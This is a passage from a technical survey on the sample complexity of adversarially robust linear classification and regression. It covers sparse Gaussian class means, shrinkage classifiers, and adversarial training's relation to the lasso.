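The teacher's norm is also only an upper bound on the norm of the learned weights. With few training examples, a vector with a much smaller L1 norm than a dense teacher may fit them all robustly. The choice of norm stops mattering as ε approaches the largest radius at which a training set is separable. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that at that radius every robust separator is a maximum-margin solution for every norm. For a sparse teacher and dense inputs, however, the L2 bound is still several times the L1 bound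 at any radius. In their simulations with a dense teacher and dense inputs, the L1 learner did much better than expected from these bounds.

In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that bounds of this type may be loose. They use the bounds as a qualitative guide and also calculate the error exactly for Gaussian inputs.

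### A lower bound for separated classes

Only a lower bound can show that a learner needs many examples. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, prove one for data on which some linear classifier has zero robust error. The classes in this data do not overlap, unlike the Gaussian classes that Schmidt and colleagues study.

Their second assumption keeps ordinary learning easy. They define the aspect ratio ρ as the L2 diameter of the data divided by the L2 margin, which is the distance from the best boundary to the nearest input. For any fixed ρ above 20, they compare two rates:

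- For every learning algorithm there is a distribution with aspect ratio at most ρ on which its expected robust error is at least of order d/n.
- On every such distribution, the maximum-margin algorithm has expected ordinary error of order at most ρ²/n.

Reaching a robust error of t can therefore take about d/t examples, while reaching an ordinary error of t takes about ρ²/t, which does not depend on d. Earlier work by Cullina and colleagues on the VC dimension already implied a d/n lower bound on the robust error after n examples for some distribution, but that distribution could have been just as hard to learn without an attack.

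The hard distributions put the inputs on d parallel line segments, one starting on each coordinate axis. The lower part of each segment has label −1 and the upper part has label +1. A gap separates the two parts, and for sup-norm attacks it takes up four-ninths of the segment. The gaps are at slightly different heights, all close to the middle.

Any flat boundary that passes through all d gaps classifies every input correctly, and wide gaps make such a boundary easy to find. But a perfectly robust boundary must pass through the exact centre of every gap, because the inputs at the edges of the gaps lie barely more than ε away from it. In a sample of n examples, about n/d fall on each segment, and the one nearest to the gap is typically about d/n of the segment's length from the gap's edge. The learner can therefore locate the gap only to within that distance. Errors of this size on all the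 segments leave a share of inputs of order d/n open to attack.

The robust classifier for these data has nonzero, nearly equal weights, so its L1 norm is close to √d times its L2 norm, the largest ratio possible. It is the only linear classifier with zero robust error, so no sparse linear classifier can match it. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a problem with a sparse teacher also needs d/t examples.

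The proof is also limited to algorithms that return a linear classifier, and to large n. The centres of the gaps vary by less than 1/√d of a segment's length around the middle, so a classifier that ignores the data and aims for the middle of every segment already has a robust error below 2% when d = 10,000. The d/n rate can apply only to errors smaller than that, and only once n exceeds roughly d^1.5, or a million examples for this d. The theorem therefore concerns the number of examples needed for near-perfect robustness, and leaves open how many a learner needs to reach a robust error of, say, 5%.

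The dimension comes back here because some inputs lie almost exactly ε from the robust classifier's boundary, which leaves it no margin to spare. The bound of Tsilivis and colleagues does not apply to these data for the same reason. The difference between the L1 and L2 norms cannot be the cause, because the same rate holds for L2 attacks, where an L2 limit on the weights already keeps d out of the attack term.

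*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) gives an upper bound of the same form for a slightly easier goal, in which the learner's benchmark has to withstand a stronger attack than the learner faces. The bound is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the target error t. Linear classifiers have VC dimension d + 1, so about d/t examples are enough.

### What a spare margin buys

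Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show that a positive margin after the attack makes robust learning easier. Their algorithm adapts the perceptron, which updates its weights only after a mistake. For each training example with label y, it computes the worst allowed input z for the current weights w. If the classifier gets z wrong, the algorithm adds yz to w.

A short argument limits the number of updates. Let G be the largest L2 norm of any input after an attack. Suppose that a classifier through the origin, with weights u of L2 norm 1, keeps every attacked input at least γ from its boundary. Each update raises w·u by at least γ and raises ‖w‖₂² by at most G². After m updates,

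mγ ≤ w·u ≤ ‖w‖₂ ≤ G√m,

so m is at most (G/γ)². If the algorithm stops at a random point in the sample, its expected robust error is at most (G/γ)²/(n + 1). This falls as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in the bound of Tsilivis and colleagues.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this result as independent of dimension, but under a sup-norm attack G can contain a factor of √d. An attacker can push every coordinate away from zero by ε, so G is at least ε√d. Whether (G/γ)² grows with d depends on γ. In the earlier example, where every coordinate carries 0.2 of evidence and ε = 0.1, G is 0.3√d and γ is 0.1√d, so (G/γ)² is 9 at any dimension.

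If a single coordinate with values of +1 or −1 carries all the evidence, the teacher has one nonzero weight and γ is only 0.9. The ratio (G/γ)² is then at least 123 at d = 10,000 and at least 12,300 at d = 1,000,000. If the other coordinates also lie between −1 and 1, the L1 bound for the same problem grows only with √(log d).

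## What happens to the Gaussian sample-cost gap when the class means are sparse?

When the class means are sparse enough, the gap between the number of samples needed for robust and ordinary learning shrinks from a factor of √d to a constant factor, partly because ordinary learning needs more samples. Schmidt and colleagues proved the √d gap for two Gaussian clouds with dense class means, and it holds for every algorithm, including those that limit the L1 norm of the weights. An L1 limit keeps powers of d out of the attack term, but it doesn't remove this gap because the √d comes from noise in the inputs.

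### One example for accuracy, about √d for robustness

In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is yθ, where θ is the class mean, plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. (From here on, σ without an index is this noise level, while σᵢ is still a random sign.) The L2 norm of θ is √d, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise level can be as high as cd^(1/4) for a small constant c, so in high dimensions the noise in a single coordinate can far exceed the signal.

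One training example (x, y) is enough, with high probability, for an ordinary error of at most 1%. The classifier uses w = yx as its weights. On a new example, its score in the direction of the right label averages ‖θ‖₂² = d. Most of the variation in the score comes from the inner product of the two examples' noise vectors, which has standard deviation σ²√d = c²d. The average score is therefore about 1/c² standard deviations above zero, whatever the dimension. With c = 0.6, that is 2.8 standard deviations, which gives an error of about 0.3%.

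For robustness, they average the examples, w = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and prove that the robust error is at most 1% under these conditions:

- If ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough.
- If ε lies between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough.

The second condition comes from the L1 norm of w. Each entry of w contains noise of size σ/√n. When this noise is larger than 1, the L1 norm is around dσ/√n, so the attack lowers the average score, which is d, by about εdσ/√n. The classifier can withstand this only if n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is c²ε²√d.

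The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm. It assumes that σ = c₁d^(1/4) and that each entry of θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. If n is at most c₂ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, almost as bad as guessing. At a fixed radius ε, the number of samples needed for robust learning is therefore between order √d/log d and order √d.

The proof uses the best estimate of θ from the sample, which is z = n/(n + σ²) times the average of the yᵢxᵢ. Given the sample, new positive examples follow a Gaussian distribution centred on z, and new negative examples follow the same distribution centred on −z. If every entry of z is at most ε in size, the attacker can subtract z from each positive example and add z to each negative one. Both distributions are then centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The entries of z have variance n/(n + σ²),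 and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 log d) standard deviations in size. The attack therefore works when n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d).

This result concerns growth with d and takes effect only in very high dimensions. With c₁ = 0.6, ε = 1/4 and a single training example, the exact form of their bound is practically zero at d = 10,000 and reaches 0.43 at about d = 1.6 million.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar gap for transformers that infer a classifier from labelled examples in their input. Ordinary prediction needs one example to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs order √d. The theorem keeps the noise level constant but assumes an attack strong enough to cancel all but a constant part of the mean's length. The guarantee is for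 the worst rotation of the data, so it does not cover a learner that knows the mean is sparse.

The gap also depends on the kind of noise. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class's value slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, and robust linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, at the radii they can withstand. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, and it needs only one example to be robust. The class means in this model are dense, so the gap can disappear without sparsity.

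### The lower bound assumes a dense mean

A vector θ with independent Gaussian entries almost surely has no zeros. The lower bound is an average over such vectors, so it does not rule out an algorithm that fails on almost all of them but learns every sparse mean from a few examples.

Part of the argument still holds when the mean is sparse, although Schmidt and colleagues do not state this version. Suppose that the mean θ has s nonzero entries, again drawn from a standard Gaussian, and that the learner knows their positions. The remaining coordinates contain only noise unrelated to the label, so the proof works with s in place of d. The mean now has length about √s, and the matching noise level is σ = cs^(1/4). One example is then enough for ordinary learning, while robust learning needs between ε²√s/log s and ε²√s examples, up to constants. A learner that doesn't know the positions can do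 no better, so robust learning with a sparse mean still needs at least about √s examples.

### Where √d enters the L1 bound

The following calculation applies the L1 theorem to this Gaussian model. It is not in either of the papers that it combines.

If the mean has all d entries equal to 1, a classifier with weight 1/d on every coordinate has an L1 norm of 1. Its score averages 1 with a standard deviation of only σ/√d, and the attack lowers it by ε, so almost every example keeps a worst-case score close to 1 − ε. A limit of W = 1 therefore allows an excellent robust classifier, and the attack term is only ε/(2√n).

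The ordinary term is larger. Under an L1 limit of 1, it equals the expected size of the largest coordinate after averaging the n examples with random signs. The signal contributes at most 1/√n, and the noise contributes the largest of d Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ/√n, which is at most σ√(2 log(2d)/n) on average. To keep this below a fixed fraction of the margin, n must be of order σ² log d. With σ = cd^(1/4), that is of order √d log d, which is above the lower bound of √d/log d and so consistent with it.

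At d = 10,000, c = 0.6 and ε = 1/4, the noise contributes 26.7/√n to the bound and the attack contributes 0.125/√n. Removing the attack therefore hardly changes the bound, even though ordinary learning needs only one example. The one-example classifier w = yx has a very large L1 norm relative to its score. After rescaling to an L1 norm of 1, its average score is only 0.21. This is enough for accuracy because the noise in the score is even smaller, but an attack of radius 0.25 removes all of it. The L1 bound requires a classifier whose score is large relative to its L1 norm, and such a classifier is also robust.

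Suppose θ has s entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A classifier with weight 1/s on each useful coordinate has an L1 norm of 1, an average score of 1 and an average worst-case score of 1 − ε. With noise σ = cs^(1/4), the bound requires on the order of √s log d examples. At s = 100 and d = 10,000, the noise contributes 8.4/√n instead of 26.7/√n, so the same guarantee needs a tenth as many examples.

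This saving comes from the noise, which has to be lower in the sparse problem because the mean is shorter. The bound is of order σ² log d in both cases, and a dense mean with the lower noise level would have the same bound. To find out whether enforcing sparsity helps, we have to compare different learners on the same sparse problem.

### The best robust classifier shrinks the mean

For that comparison we need the robust error of a given linear classifier. Its worst-case score is Gaussian, with mean w·θ − ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, the robust error is

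Φ( −(w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

The best weights have the same signs as the entries of θ, which turns the numerator into Σⱼ |wⱼ|(|θⱼ| − ε). A coordinate with |θⱼ| below ε can only lower this sum, so its weight should be zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the other weights should be proportional to |θⱼ| − ε. The best linear classifier is therefore

wⱼ = sign(θⱼ) max{|θⱼ| − ε, 0}.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, simplify a result by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal to show that no other classifier, linear or not, has a lower robust error. The attacker can move each class mean towards zero by up to ε in every coordinate, which leaves two Gaussians centred on w and −w. The best classifier for those two Gaussians has an error rate equal to this classifier's robust error. The theorem also covers correlated noise,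 where the shrinkage depends on the covariance.

They define the *adversarial signal-to-noise ratio* as r = 2‖w‖₂/σ for this shrunken vector w. The lowest possible robust error is Φ(−r/2). Without an attack, w = θ and r is the usual signal-to-noise ratio 2‖θ‖₂/σ.

Two means of the same length can have very different adversarial ratios. Dan and colleagues compare two means of length 6 with σ = 1 and ε = 6/√d:

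| Class mean | Shrunken mean | Lowest ordinary error | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/√d in every coordinate | all zeros | about 10⁻⁹ | 1/2 |
| 6 in one coordinate, 0 elsewhere | 6 − 6/√d in one coordinate | about 10⁻⁹ | Φ(−(6 − 6/√d)) |

At d = 10,000, ε is 0.06 and the sparse mean's robust error is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. (The paper gives the limit of this error for large d as 10⁻⁸, but the limit is Φ(−6), which is about 10⁻⁹.) No amount of data helps with the dense mean, because the attack can make its two classes identical. This effect of sparsity is separate from the sample-cost gap, which is about how many examples a learner needs when a good robust classifier exists.

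Shrinkage can also produce a sparse classifier from a dense mean. In simulations with 50 coordinates and ε = 0.1, Dan and colleagues used means with one large entry and 49 entries equal to 0.1. The best robust classifier puts all its weight on the large entry. The averaging classifier approaches θ as n grows, and in the simulations its excess robust error levelled off above zero. When the large entry is 1.1, the formula above gives a robust error of 19.9% for averaging with unlimited data, compared with 15.9% for the best classifier.

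### Three learners on the same sparse problem

Consider d = 10,000 coordinates, of which s = 100, at unknown positions, have a mean of size 1. Set σ = 0.6 × 100^(1/4), or about 1.9, and ε = 0.25. The first learner averages the examples. The second shrinks every entry of that average towards zero by ε, which is Dan and colleagues' rule for noise known to be uncorrelated. The third uses a threshold, as in *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding* (Donoho and Jin, 2008). It multiplies each entry of the average by √n/σ to get a z-score. Coordinates with z-scores above the threshold get a weight of +1, those with z-scores below minus the threshold get −1, and the rest get 0.

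The table shows approximately how many examples each learner needs. The numbers come from the error formula, using the average size of the weights and a threshold of about 3.

| Learner | For 1% ordinary error | For 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 90 | 15,000 |
| Average shrunk by ε | 40 | 150 |
| Average with a threshold | 25 | 40 |

Averaging fails under attack because it gives each of the 9,900 useless coordinates a small random weight, about 0.8σ/√n in size. These weights hardly affect ordinary accuracy once n is around 100, but their absolute values add up, and the attacker can exploit all of them. In general, when s is well below d, averaging needs on the order of ε²d²/s^(3/2) examples to withstand the attack.

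Both of the other learners set most of the useless weights to zero. The shrinking rule does this without assuming that θ is sparse, because ε is larger than most of the noise in the average. The thresholding learner needs only about 1.6 times as many examples for robustness as for accuracy. The data and the attack are the same in every row, so enforcing sparsity reduces the number of examples needed for robustness here, by a factor of several hundred compared with averaging.

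### Finding the useful coordinates is expensive even without an attack

When the learner knows which s coordinates are useful, ordinary learning takes one example. When it doesn't, the z-scores of the useful coordinates have to stand out from those of the useless ones. The largest z-score among d useless coordinates is about √(2 log d), while the useful ones average √n/σ. *Sparse classification boundaries* (Ingster, Pouet and Tsybakov, 2009) points out that once √n/σ exceeds twice √(2 log d), a threshold at √(2 log d) finds exactly the useful coordinates with probability tending to 1. This takes n > 8σ² log d examples, which is of order √s log d at our noise level.

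A robust classifier then needs no further examples. It puts weight ±1 on each of the s coordinates, so its worst-case score has mean s(1 − ε) and standard deviation σ√s. For fixed ε below 1, the robust error tends to zero as s grows. Robust classification therefore needs a number of samples at most of order √s log d.

Ordinary learning can be almost as expensive. Moryoussef and Kipnis (2026), in *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features*, study Gaussian classes whose means differ in a few randomly chosen coordinates. For two classes, their boundary agrees with the one in earlier work by Donoho and Jin. Write the expected number of useful coordinates as s = d^(1−β), with β between 1/2 and 1. In the notation used here, no classifier does better than chance in the limit if n is below 2ρσ² log d, where

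- ρ = β − 1/2 when β is at most 3/4;
- ρ = (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is larger.

For s = d^(1/4), the limit is n = σ² log d/2. Since σ² = c²√s, this is of order √s log d, the same order as the upper bound for robust learning. So when s is any fixed power of d below √d, robust learning needs only a constant times as many samples as ordinary learning.

Ingster and colleagues prove a similar boundary that extends to larger s, up to d^(2/3) at this noise level. For s = √d, the boundary is at σ² log d/4. In their model, one class has mean zero and the other has a sparse mean with positive entries, whereas the classes in Schmidt and colleagues' model have opposite means. Applying the result to that model for s between √d and d^(2/3) is therefore an inference, though the noise and the search for useful coordinates are the same.

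These boundaries assume that the two classes are far enough apart for near-perfect classification once the learner knows θ. *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification* (Azar and Nadler, 2024) considers classes whose separation λ = ‖θ‖₂²/σ² stays fixed as d grows. If s = d^α with α below 1/2, a learner with only labelled examples needs about 2(1 − α)s log d/λ of them. With fewer, every classifier is no better than chance for some sparse mean. For unit entries, λ = s/σ², so the requirement becomes 2(1 − α)σ² log d, which has the same σ² log d growth as before. The constant is larger than in the boundaries above because a classifier can miss fewer useful coordinates when the classes are weakly separated.

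Above s = d^(2/3), ordinary learning can succeed without finding the useful coordinates. The averaging classifier's score has mean s and standard deviation about σ²√(d/n), so averaging is accurate once n is of order σ⁴d/s², which is d/s at our noise level. This is less than √s when s is larger than d^(2/3), so the gap reopens and reaches about √d when s = d.

The table gives these results for fixed ε and omits constants. The entries √d and √s also omit logarithms. The noise is of order d^(1/4) in the first row and s^(1/4) in the others.

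| Class mean | Ordinary sample cost | Robust sample cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | √d |
| s nonzero entries, known positions | 1 | √s |
| Unknown positions, s below d^(2/3) | √s log d | √s log d |
| Unknown positions, s above d^(2/3) | at most d/s | √s |

The gap in the third row is small for two reasons. Robust learning needs fewer samples than in the dense problem, and not knowing which coordinates of the means are nonzero raises the number needed for ordinary learning from 1 to √s log d.

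### Approaching the best possible error

Schmidt and colleagues let the signal-to-noise ratio grow with d and ask how many samples a learner needs to reach a small error such as 1%. Dan and colleagues instead fix the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r and ask how fast a learner approaches the lowest possible robust error as the number of samples n grows. Their rule estimates the mean and the noise covariance from the data, then applies the shrinkage formula. For fixed r, its excess robust error is of order d/n, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The constant in the rate falls roughly as exp(−r²/8).

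Ordinary learning has the same rate when its own signal-to-noise ratio is r, so in this setting an attack makes learning harder only by lowering the ratio. This is consistent with the √d gap because the two results concern different sample sizes. The rule of Dan and colleagues inverts an estimated covariance matrix, which requires n to be larger than d, while the √d gap appears when n is far below d.

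Sparsity improves the rate for ordinary, non-adversarial error. *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Cai and Zhang, 2018) considers Gaussian classes whose best linear classifier has at most s nonzero weights. It proves that, for a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the best achievable excess error with n samples in d dimensions is of order s log d/n. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, the factor s log d is about 920, compared with 10,000 without sparsity, ignoring constants.

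The same rate should hold for robust learning, but this is an inference from proofs in the two papers. For the lower bound, Dan and colleagues convert an ordinary problem into a robust one that is at least as hard. When the noise is uncorrelated, they move each nonzero entry of the mean away from zero by ε, so that the attack only cancels the change. Zero entries can stay at zero, so a sparse problem remains sparse. When the noise is correlated, the conversion still keeps a sparse best classifier sparse. The lower bound of order s log d/n from Cai and Zhang therefore also applies to robust learning.

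For the upper bound, suppose that the noise is uncorrelated with σ = 1. Let θ̂ be any estimate of the mean and ŵ its shrunken version. The algebra in the proof by Dan and colleagues then shows that the argument of Φ in the robust error is worse than the best possible value by at most

‖θ̂ − θ‖₂² / (2‖ŵ‖₂).

They take θ̂ to be the plain average, whose squared error is about d/n. When θ is s-sparse, a suitably thresholded average has squared error of order s log d/n, and the excess robust error is of the same order. This upper bound covers only uncorrelated noise, while the lower bound covers a wider class of problems. The closest published result may be the lower bound for sparse models in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020), which concerns predicting a number instead of a class.

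The full inequality in that proof also subtracts a term for the part of the mean that shrinkage removes. If an entry of θ and its estimate are both smaller than ε, this term cancels that entry's estimation error. So entries well below ε add nothing to the excess error once n is large enough to keep their estimates below ε too. Robust learning can therefore be a sparse problem even when the mean has thousands of small nonzero entries that make ordinary learning a dense one.

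## Does adversarial training already favour sparse weights?

Adversarial training against sup-norm attacks often favours sparse weights in linear models, because the attack puts the L1 norm of the weights into the training loss, and penalties on the L1 norm tend to set weights exactly to zero. The effect depends on the attack radius. If the radius is too small, adversarial training can fit the training data exactly, including the noise. Most of the theory concerns linear regression, where the model predicts a number y, rather than a class, as x·β, and β is the vector of weights (also called coefficients).

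### The worst squared error

Let r = y − x·β be the prediction error on an unaltered example. An attack η with every |ηⱼ| ≤ ε changes it to r − η·β. As with classifiers, the attacker can give η·β any value from −ε‖β‖₁ to ε‖β‖₁, and the squared error is largest when the whole amount pushes r further from zero. Therefore

max over x′ of (y − x′·β)² = (|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖₁)².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove this for attacks in any norm, with the dual norm in place of the L1 norm. Averaging over the training set and expanding the square gives the adversarial training loss:

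mean of r² + 2ε‖β‖₁ × (mean of |r|) + ε²‖β‖₁².

The lasso, a standard method for sparse regression, minimizes the mean of r² plus λ‖β‖₁, where the user chooses λ. Adversarial training replaces the fixed λ with 2ε times the average absolute error, so the multiplier shrinks as the fit improves. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.2 when the average error is 1 and 0.02 when the average error is 0.1. The squared L1 term has no counterpart in the lasso, but it matters little when ε‖β‖₁ is small compared with the average error.

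Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which the two methods have the same solutions. Suppose that all outputs are positive, each input coordinate averages zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds the corresponding output. Then every r is positive or zero, so the mean of |r| equals the average output for any such β. The penalty therefore depends on β only through ‖β‖₁, and each ε corresponds to some λ.

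On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with 10 input variables, the two methods produced almost identical weights as the penalty varied. Raising ε shrinks the weights and sets more of them to zero, and all of them are zero once ε reaches maxⱼ |Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ| / Σᵢ |yᵢ|.

### At small radii the model fits every example exactly

When there are more coordinates than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data perfectly. The lasso approaches a perfect fit only as λ goes to zero, whereas adversarial training fits the data perfectly at every radius up to a positive threshold.

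A single training example shows why. Let y = 1 and let the largest coordinate of x equal 1, with all the weight b on that coordinate. The lasso minimizes (1 − b)² + λb, which gives b = 1 − λ/2 and leaves some error for any positive λ. Adversarial training minimizes (|1 − b| + εb)². The minimum is at b = 1, a perfect fit, for any ε below 1 and at b = 0 for any ε above 1.

With n examples, the solution for small ε is the minimum-L1-norm interpolator, meaning the vector with the smallest L1 norm among those that fit every example. When this vector is unique, it has at most n nonzero weights. To find the threshold, let the model miss example i by a small amount t. This adds 2ε‖β‖₁t/n to the loss through the average absolute error. It also lets the L1 norm fall by up to aᵢt for some rate aᵢ, which saves 2ε²‖β‖₁aᵢt. The change doesn't pay if εaᵢ ≤ 1/n, so the perfect fit is optimal as long as

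ε ≤ 1/(n maxᵢ aᵢ).

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this condition is exact when the aᵢ are the absolute values of the solution to a dual optimization problem. In their simulations with 60 examples and 200 coordinates, the training error fell gradually for the lasso as λ shrank, but dropped abruptly to zero for adversarial training at the predicted radius.

### Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

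Suppose that yᵢ = xᵢ·β\* + eᵢ, where β\* is the vector of teacher weights and eᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The usual guarantees for the lasso require λ to be proportional to σ, which is rarely known in advance. In adversarial training, the multiplier on ‖β‖₁ scales with σ automatically. When β is near β\*, the average absolute error is about 0.8σ, so the multiplier is about 1.6εσ.

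Ribeiro and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If

ε > 3 maxⱼ |Σᵢ xᵢⱼeᵢ| / Σᵢ |eᵢ|,

then the mean squared difference between the learned and the teacher predictions on the training inputs is at most 8ε‖β\*‖₁ (mean of |eᵢ| + 10ε‖β\*‖₁). Doubling the noise doubles both sides of the fraction and leaves the required ε unchanged. When all inputs lie between −M and M, a radius of order M√(log d/n) is enough. The error is then of order σM‖β\*‖₁√(log d/n), which has no power of d if M and ‖β\*‖₁ stay fixed.

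For large n, this radius is above the threshold at which adversarial training stops fitting the training data perfectly. A model that fits every example reproduces the noise, so its squared distance from the teacher's predictions stays near σ² and cannot satisfy a bound that shrinks with n. Since the noise is unobserved, Ribeiro and colleagues also tried setting ε from simulated noise, using a data set for predicting a wheat trait from genes. The resulting model was about as accurate as a lasso with λ tuned by cross-validation.

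The square-root lasso, which minimizes the square root of the mean squared error plus λ‖β‖₁, also needs no estimate of σ. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that it and adversarial training belong to one family. In this family the attacker has a separate radius tᵢ for each example and a limit on the average of tᵢᵖ, with p between 2 and infinity. When p is infinite, every example has the same radius, as in adversarial training. When p = 2, the attacker does best by making tᵢ proportional to |rᵢ|, and the loss becomes the square of the square-root lasso's. All methods in the family have the same error rates and can be used without knowing σ.

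### The error rate for sparse teachers

The bound of order √(log d/n) does not use hard sparsity. Xie and Huo, in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, prove a faster rate when β\* has at most s nonzero entries and d is larger than n. They treat the inputs as fixed, scale each coordinate to a root-mean-square value of at most 1, and assume Gaussian noise.

They also need a *restricted eigenvalue condition*, which rules out inputs so alike that different sparse weight vectors give almost the same predictions. For some constant γ > 0, the root-mean-square of xᵢ·v over the sample must be at least γ‖v‖₂ for every vector v whose L1 norm outside some set of s coordinates is at most three times its L1 norm inside the set.

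With ε of about 5.7√(log d/n), the mean squared difference from the teacher's predictions is then, with high probability and for fixed γ, at most of order

max{σ², ‖β\*‖₂²} × s log d/n.

Adversarial training and the lasso both have the rate s log d/n, where s log d is about 92 for d = 10,000 and s = 10. No method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case over s-sparse teachers, so adversarial training is close to the best possible by this measure.

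The lasso's bound, however, contains σ² without ‖β\*‖₂², so it vanishes when there is no noise. The extra ‖β\*‖₂² term in the bound for adversarial training may come from the proof. A short calculation shows that, with uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and no noise, the teacher weights minimize the expected robust loss whenever ε is at most about 0.8/√s.

In simulations with 500 coordinates, 8 of them useful, Xie and Huo found that the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. With 400 examples, the estimates of all eight nonzero weights were still 0.02 to 0.04 too small, as one would expect from a penalty that shrinks every weight.

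The radius in this theorem is a tuning parameter that shrinks as n grows, while a real attacker's radius stays the same. At d = 10,000, an attack radius of 0.1 equals √(log d/n) when n is about 920, and a radius of 0.01 equals it when n is about 92,000. With fewer examples, training at the attacker's radius penalizes the L1 norm less than training at the theorem's radius would. With many more, it shrinks the weights further than estimating the teacher requires.

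### How often zero weights come out as zero

A small prediction error doesn't guarantee that the model has found the right coordinates. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) studies this question with d fixed and n growing, for attack radii ε = η/n^c. If c is above 1/2, the attack has no effect on the limiting distribution of the weights. If c is below 1/2, the attack's effect dominates, and the learned weights approach the teacher's more slowly than 1/√n. At c = 1/2, weights that are zero in the teacher have a positive probability of being exactly zero in the learned model. This does not hold for attacks in an Lp norm with 1 < p < ∞.

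For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, a useless coordinate gets zero weight under the limit formula when a standard Gaussian variable is smaller in absolute value than η√(2/π), whatever σ is. With η = 1, this happens for 57% of useless coordinates, and the chance that seven useless coordinates all get zero weight is 2%. With η = 3, these figures rise to 98% and 89%, but each nonzero weight then shrinks by about 2.4σ/√n. For any fixed η, the probability of selecting exactly the right coordinates stays below 1 even with unlimited data.

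Xie and Huo fix this by fitting the model twice, first without an attack and then with an attacker who can move coordinate j by up to ε divided by the size of its first estimate. The attacker can therefore move coordinates with estimates near zero very far, and the probability of selecting the right set tends to 1 for c between 1/2 and 1. This method selects variables, but it no longer trains against the sup-norm attack that the model will face. *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation* (2026) extends the result on exact zeros to precision matrices, the inverses of covariance matrices.

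Finding zeros can also conflict with estimating the other weights accurately. Xie and Huo ran linear simulations with 10 coordinates, 3 of them useful. With 1,000 examples, the L2 distance from the teacher was 0.065 for ε = 1/√n and 0.044 for ε = 1/n. The smaller radius left the useless weights nonzero but gave the more accurate vector at every sample size they tried.

### Accurate weights can have a large robust error

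The results so far measure the distance from the teacher on unattacked inputs. For the error under attack, take uncorrelated Gaussian inputs with variance 1 and write D = ‖β − β\*‖₂. The mean squared error on new data under an attack of radius ε is

D² + σ² + 2ε√(2/π) ‖β‖₁ √(D² + σ²) + ε²‖β‖₁².

This is a special case of a formula in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021). The table uses it for a teacher with ten weights of 1, any number of zero weights, and σ = 1.

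| Learned weights | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the teacher | 1.0 | 3.6 | 34 |
| Ten weights of 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 29 |
| All zero | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The teacher's exact weights are nearly optimal at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.5, they give three times the error of always predicting zero, which is the best a linear model can do for any ε above about 0.38. For inputs of this kind, the best robust weights are the teacher's weights shrunk by a common amount, just as the best robust classifier for Gaussian classes shrinks the class mean. These weights are at least as sparse as the teacher's, and more data cannot reduce the robust error below the level they achieve.

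The rate s log d/n therefore doesn't carry over directly to robust error. A general inequality from Ribeiro and colleagues links the two:

√(robust error) ≤ √(ordinary error) + ε‖β‖₁.

Xie and Huo prove that the learned L1 norm is at most 9 times the teacher's. This bound rules out a dependence on √d in the attack term when the teacher's L1 norm is fixed, but it is too loose to show how many examples are needed to bring the robust error close to its minimum. In the experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, the training radius with the lowest robust error did not always equal the radius used in testing.

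With correlated inputs, the best robust weights can be dense even when the teacher is sparse. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* shows this for L2 attacks, against which it helps to spread weight over correlated coordinates. Estimating the best robust weights then also requires estimating the input covariance, and the paper's lower bound on the estimation error stays above zero even when the outputs are noiseless.

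A similar limit applies beyond linear models. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) finds that an attack does not change the best rate for estimating a smooth function as long as the attack's radius is below a critical size, which shrinks as n grows. Above that size, the radius determines the error, and more data no longer improves the rate.

### When an explicit L1 penalty is still needed

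Xing and colleagues find that adversarial training fails when d is much larger than n, and that adding an L1 penalty fixes this. Their conclusion seems to be the opposite of Xie and Huo's.

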